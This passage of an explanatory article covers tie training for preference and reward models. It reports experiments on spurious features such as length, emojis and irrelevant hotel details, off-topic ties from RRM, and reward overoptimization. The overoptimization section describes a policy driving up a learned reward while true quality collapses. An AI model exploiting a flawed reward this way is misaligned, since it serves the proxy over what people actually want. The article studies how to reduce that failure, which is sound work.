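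Moya, Semendinger and colleagues used data like this in their neural-network experiment. Labels followed a hidden quality, and a random network scrambled the features before they reached the reward model. Without ties, the reward model's accuracy levelled off at only about 25% once the spurious correlation reversed, even with a larger training set. The warning about spurious features therefore still holds, but it depends on how well the model can detect quality, not on mean bias or leakage alone.

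### What tie training does

Tie training adds pairs of answers that have equal quality but different spurious features. The developer picks the winner of each pair at random and trains with the ordinary DPO loss. On average, the random labels push the reward difference Δ towards zero, just as a half-win label would. Because the two answers match in accuracy, Δ comes entirely from the reward for length, so a tie directly changes only the weight on length.

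This explains why random winners can help here even though Chen and colleagues found that tied pairs lowered the performance of ordinary DPO. Their ties were translations that had similar scores but differed in content. Choosing winners randomly or arbitrarily for such pairs also limits the rewards for content.

If ties make up a share p of the training data, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues show that in a simplified case the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

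(1 − p)v / [(1 − p)v + p × v_tie],

where v and v_tie measure how widely the spurious feature varies in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 30% ties that vary as much as ordinary pairs, at most 70% of the weight remains. If they vary five times as much, at most 32% does. A tie between a very long and a very short answer is therefore worth more than one between two answers of similar length.

The general theorem needs a further condition, set out in the appendix, that adding ties must not strengthen the remaining data's pull towards the spurious features. With a single spurious feature the condition is unnecessary. Adding ties to the two equations above gives a remaining share of

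(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) / [(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) + p × v_tie],

which is always below one. In the third row of the earlier table, 30% ties with v_tie at 1 would cut the reward for length from 0.27 to 0.17. They would also raise the reward for accuracy from 0.27 to 0.32, because length no longer takes as much of the credit. And if the two channels already cancel, the ties change nothing, since Δ is zero on every one of them.

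The tied pairs do not have to match exactly in their causal features. In a simulation where they differed slightly in those features and much more in spurious ones, the spurious weights still fell sharply and the causal weights moved closer to their correct values.

In the neural-network experiment, making a quarter of the training pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%. The ties had little effect when the training set was small, because sampling error hid the difference.

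### The hotel experiment

In their main test on a language model, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to pick the better of two invented hotels given a traveller's situation. True quality depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, including the building's age and the lobby's size, had no effect on quality but correlated strongly with it in the 5,000 training pairs.

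The team made ties from pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, and these ties made up 30% of the training data. In the stronger version, one hotel in each pair, chosen at random, got the most attractive irrelevant details and the other got the least attractive. In the weaker version, the irrelevant details still followed the small difference in quality.

| Training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, no correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
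|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Weaker ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Stronger ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The stronger ties removed most of the accuracy loss from a reversed correlation without lowering accuracy on familiar data. In a separate set of runs, making just 10% of the data ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the gain at 50%.

But the model still used the irrelevant details. If it had not, all three accuracies in the last row would be about the same. Oddly, the model also did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. The way the team built the ties may explain this. All seven details moved together, from least to most attractive, so the ties only taught the model that their combined reward should be zero. The model could still reward a large lobby and penalise a new building by the same amount. Those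 errors would cancel out when the details all moved together, but not when each varied on its own. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues note in their theory that ties act only along the directions in which they vary.

### Which ties teach most

The model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues ask which ties a developer should add when there is room for only some.

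They derive how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This depends partly on how strongly the tie pushes the model, which is tanh(Δ/2)/2, where Δ is the false gap in the model's current rewards for the tied pair. The strength is 0.12 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.38 for a gap of 2, and it can never exceed 0.5. The reduction also depends on whether the push is against the features the model relies on. A tie can push the wrong way and increase the reliance on spurious features.

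Calculating the direction requires gradients and an estimate of how the training loss curves, which is expensive for a language model. The size of the false gap requires only that the model score both answers. It also gives a hint about direction, because a pair gets a large gap when it differs in just those features that the model rewards. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

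Δ × tanh(Δ/2).

A gap of 2 should then give about 12 times the benefit of a gap of 0.5. The simple rule is to train a model without ties, score all the candidate ties with it, and keep those with the largest gaps in either direction. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the original data and the selected ties.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One was a new version of the hotel task, in which each tie copied the seven irrelevant details from another hotel. The other used real answers to risky questions, where the safe answer always won. The team inserted small blue diamond emojis into the answers, usually more into the safe one. They made each tie by removing every diamond from a copy of the safe answer.

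| Ties added | Hotels, reversed correlation | Hotels, no correlation | Emojis, reversed correlation | Emojis, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5% under the reversed correlation and 73.4% with no correlation. Selecting a quarter of the ties recovered most of the gain available from the full pool. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The test with no correlation is an important check because a model that had learned to penalize emojis would also do well when the correlation was reversed.

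The rule that needs less compute matched the more compute-intensive calculation on hotels and beat it on emojis. With Qwen3-4B, a larger model, 500 selected ties gave 62.6% on reversed hotels, against 27.2% for random ones, but this was a single run with unstable results. Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy where the shortcut still works. On emojis, the full pool lowered accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

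Accuracy overstates how complete the repair is. The team also measured the average squared reward gap between hotels that differed only in irrelevant details. Its square root, a typical false gap, was 5.2 without ties, 2.3 with 500 random ties, 1.2 with 500 selected ties and 0.7 with the full pool. β was 0.1 in this experiment, so even a gap of 0.7 multiplies the odds between two equally good hotel profiles by about 1,000.

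Extra training with ties only partly repaired a model that had already been trained without them. A small number of ties worked better here than in fresh training, but the full pool reached only 80.2% on reversed hotels. The average squared false gap also rose from 27.4 to 32.8, even though accuracy improved.

### Ties from off-topic answers

Both of these methods require the developer to know or guess which feature is spurious. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds ties without identifying the feature, by taking two responses written for other prompts and labelling them a tie for the current prompt. Neither response answers that prompt, so any difference between them, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, should earn no reward.

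Their argument starts from an extreme form of the same problem. If 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response. If length and quality always go together, ordinary pairs can't show which one the judges cared about, however many pairs there are. Moving a response to a different prompt separates the two, because the response stays the same length but is no longer relevant.

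For each original pair, the method draws two more pairs from elsewhere in the dataset. The six responses form 15 possible comparisons for the original prompt. One is the original comparison. Eight set an on-topic response against an off-topic one, and the on-topic response always wins. The other six set two off-topic responses against each other and count as ties.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on Gemma-2-9b-it in this way, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. They also used each reward model to help train a policy. With the new reward model, the policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.27 to 8.31, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.46% to 52.49%.

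These are large gains for policies, but they come from the ties and the mixed comparisons together. The mixed comparisons alone could account for much of the improvement, since a short relevant answer now regularly beats a long irrelevant one.

Off-topic ties also carry a risk that the hotel ties do not. Some good qualities, such as clear prose or the absence of insults, do not depend on the prompt. If one off-topic response is well written and the other is a mess, labelling them a tie trains the model to give no credit for good writing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues note that their theory does not cover these ties, because the two responses differ in content and training on them therefore also changes the rewards for causal features.

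### From a false reward to overoptimization

Accuracy on new pairs shows whether a reward model relies on a spurious feature, but not what happens when a policy is trained hard against that model. In overoptimization, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the usual method for measuring this in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and tracked the scores from both as the policy moved away from its starting point.

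A small example shows how a false reward for length can produce such a curve. Suppose quality and length vary independently among the reference model's answers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is quality + c × length. People hardly mind moderate differences in length but dislike extremes, so the true value is quality − 0.1 × length². The ideal policy raises average quality to 1/β and average length to c/β.

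| β | Learned reward, c = 1 | True value, c = 1 | True value, c = 0.5 | True value, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.1 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | −20.1 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

With c at 1, the true value peaks when β is 0.2 and collapses as β falls further, while the learned reward keeps doubling each time β halves. Real answers could not improve without limit as they do in this example, but the rise and fall in true value is the familiar pattern of overoptimization. Halving the false reward for length moves the peak to a β of 0.05 and makes it about four times as high, but the true value still collapses after that. Tie training that shrinks a spurious reward without removing it should likewise allow more optimization before the true value collapses.

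The example also shows why ties between answers of ordinary length can protect against extremely long ones. Judges would usually see nothing wrong with an answer slightly longer than average, so their ties don't show how they would judge one ten times as long. But if those ties bring the reward for length to zero, the policy gets no extra reward for making answers that long.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues come closest to testing this, in a simulation with five items where the policy picks the one with the highest learned reward. When the spurious correlation disappeared or reversed, the policy lost true value. More data did not prevent the loss, but making ties a quarter of the training data reduced it. But the policy cannot drift towards ever longer answers, so the simulation does not produce an overoptimization curve.

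### Would the discarded human ties do the same?

The ties in these experiments are constructed, so they differ from the human ties a developer might have discarded. Training on those human ties would not necessarily bring the same gains.

Constructed ties and human ties provide different evidence in the earlier example, where length and the estimate of accuracy are equally noisy signs of quality. A constructed tie varies the length and holds the estimate of accuracy fixed, so it is evidence against length alone. In a human tie, the two answers usually differ in both. If judges respond only to true quality, their wins, losses and ties give no reason to weight one sign more than the other, so the best reward model still gives length and accuracy equal weight after the ties are put back in. Half-win labels would make both weights smaller, but a lower β would offset that.

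Ties from human annotators serve the same purpose as constructed ties when the two answers have the same content and differ only in a feature such as bullet points. Such pairs are probably more common when both answers come from the same model.

Judges who like a spurious feature are a harder problem. Suppose a judge values an extra paragraph of padding as much as the correction of a small error. If two answers differ only by that paragraph, the judge will prefer the longer one. The judge will call a tie between a padded answer that contains the error and a shorter one that is correct, and training on such ties teaches the reward model to value padding as much as the judge does. Constructed ties can correct this bias because the developer, not the judge, decides that padding is worth nothing.

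The selection rule needs no list of spurious features, but using it to find useful ties in a saved dataset could backfire when the ties come from human judges. If the model predicts a large gap between tied answers, the model may be wrong, or the judge may have been careless. In the earlier example of judges who tie 10% of pairs without reading, careless ties make up 18% of all ties between equal answers, but about half of those between answers with a true gap of 3. A developer who kept the ties with the largest predicted gaps would collect many of these mistakes, and would need a second judge to check each pair before training on it.
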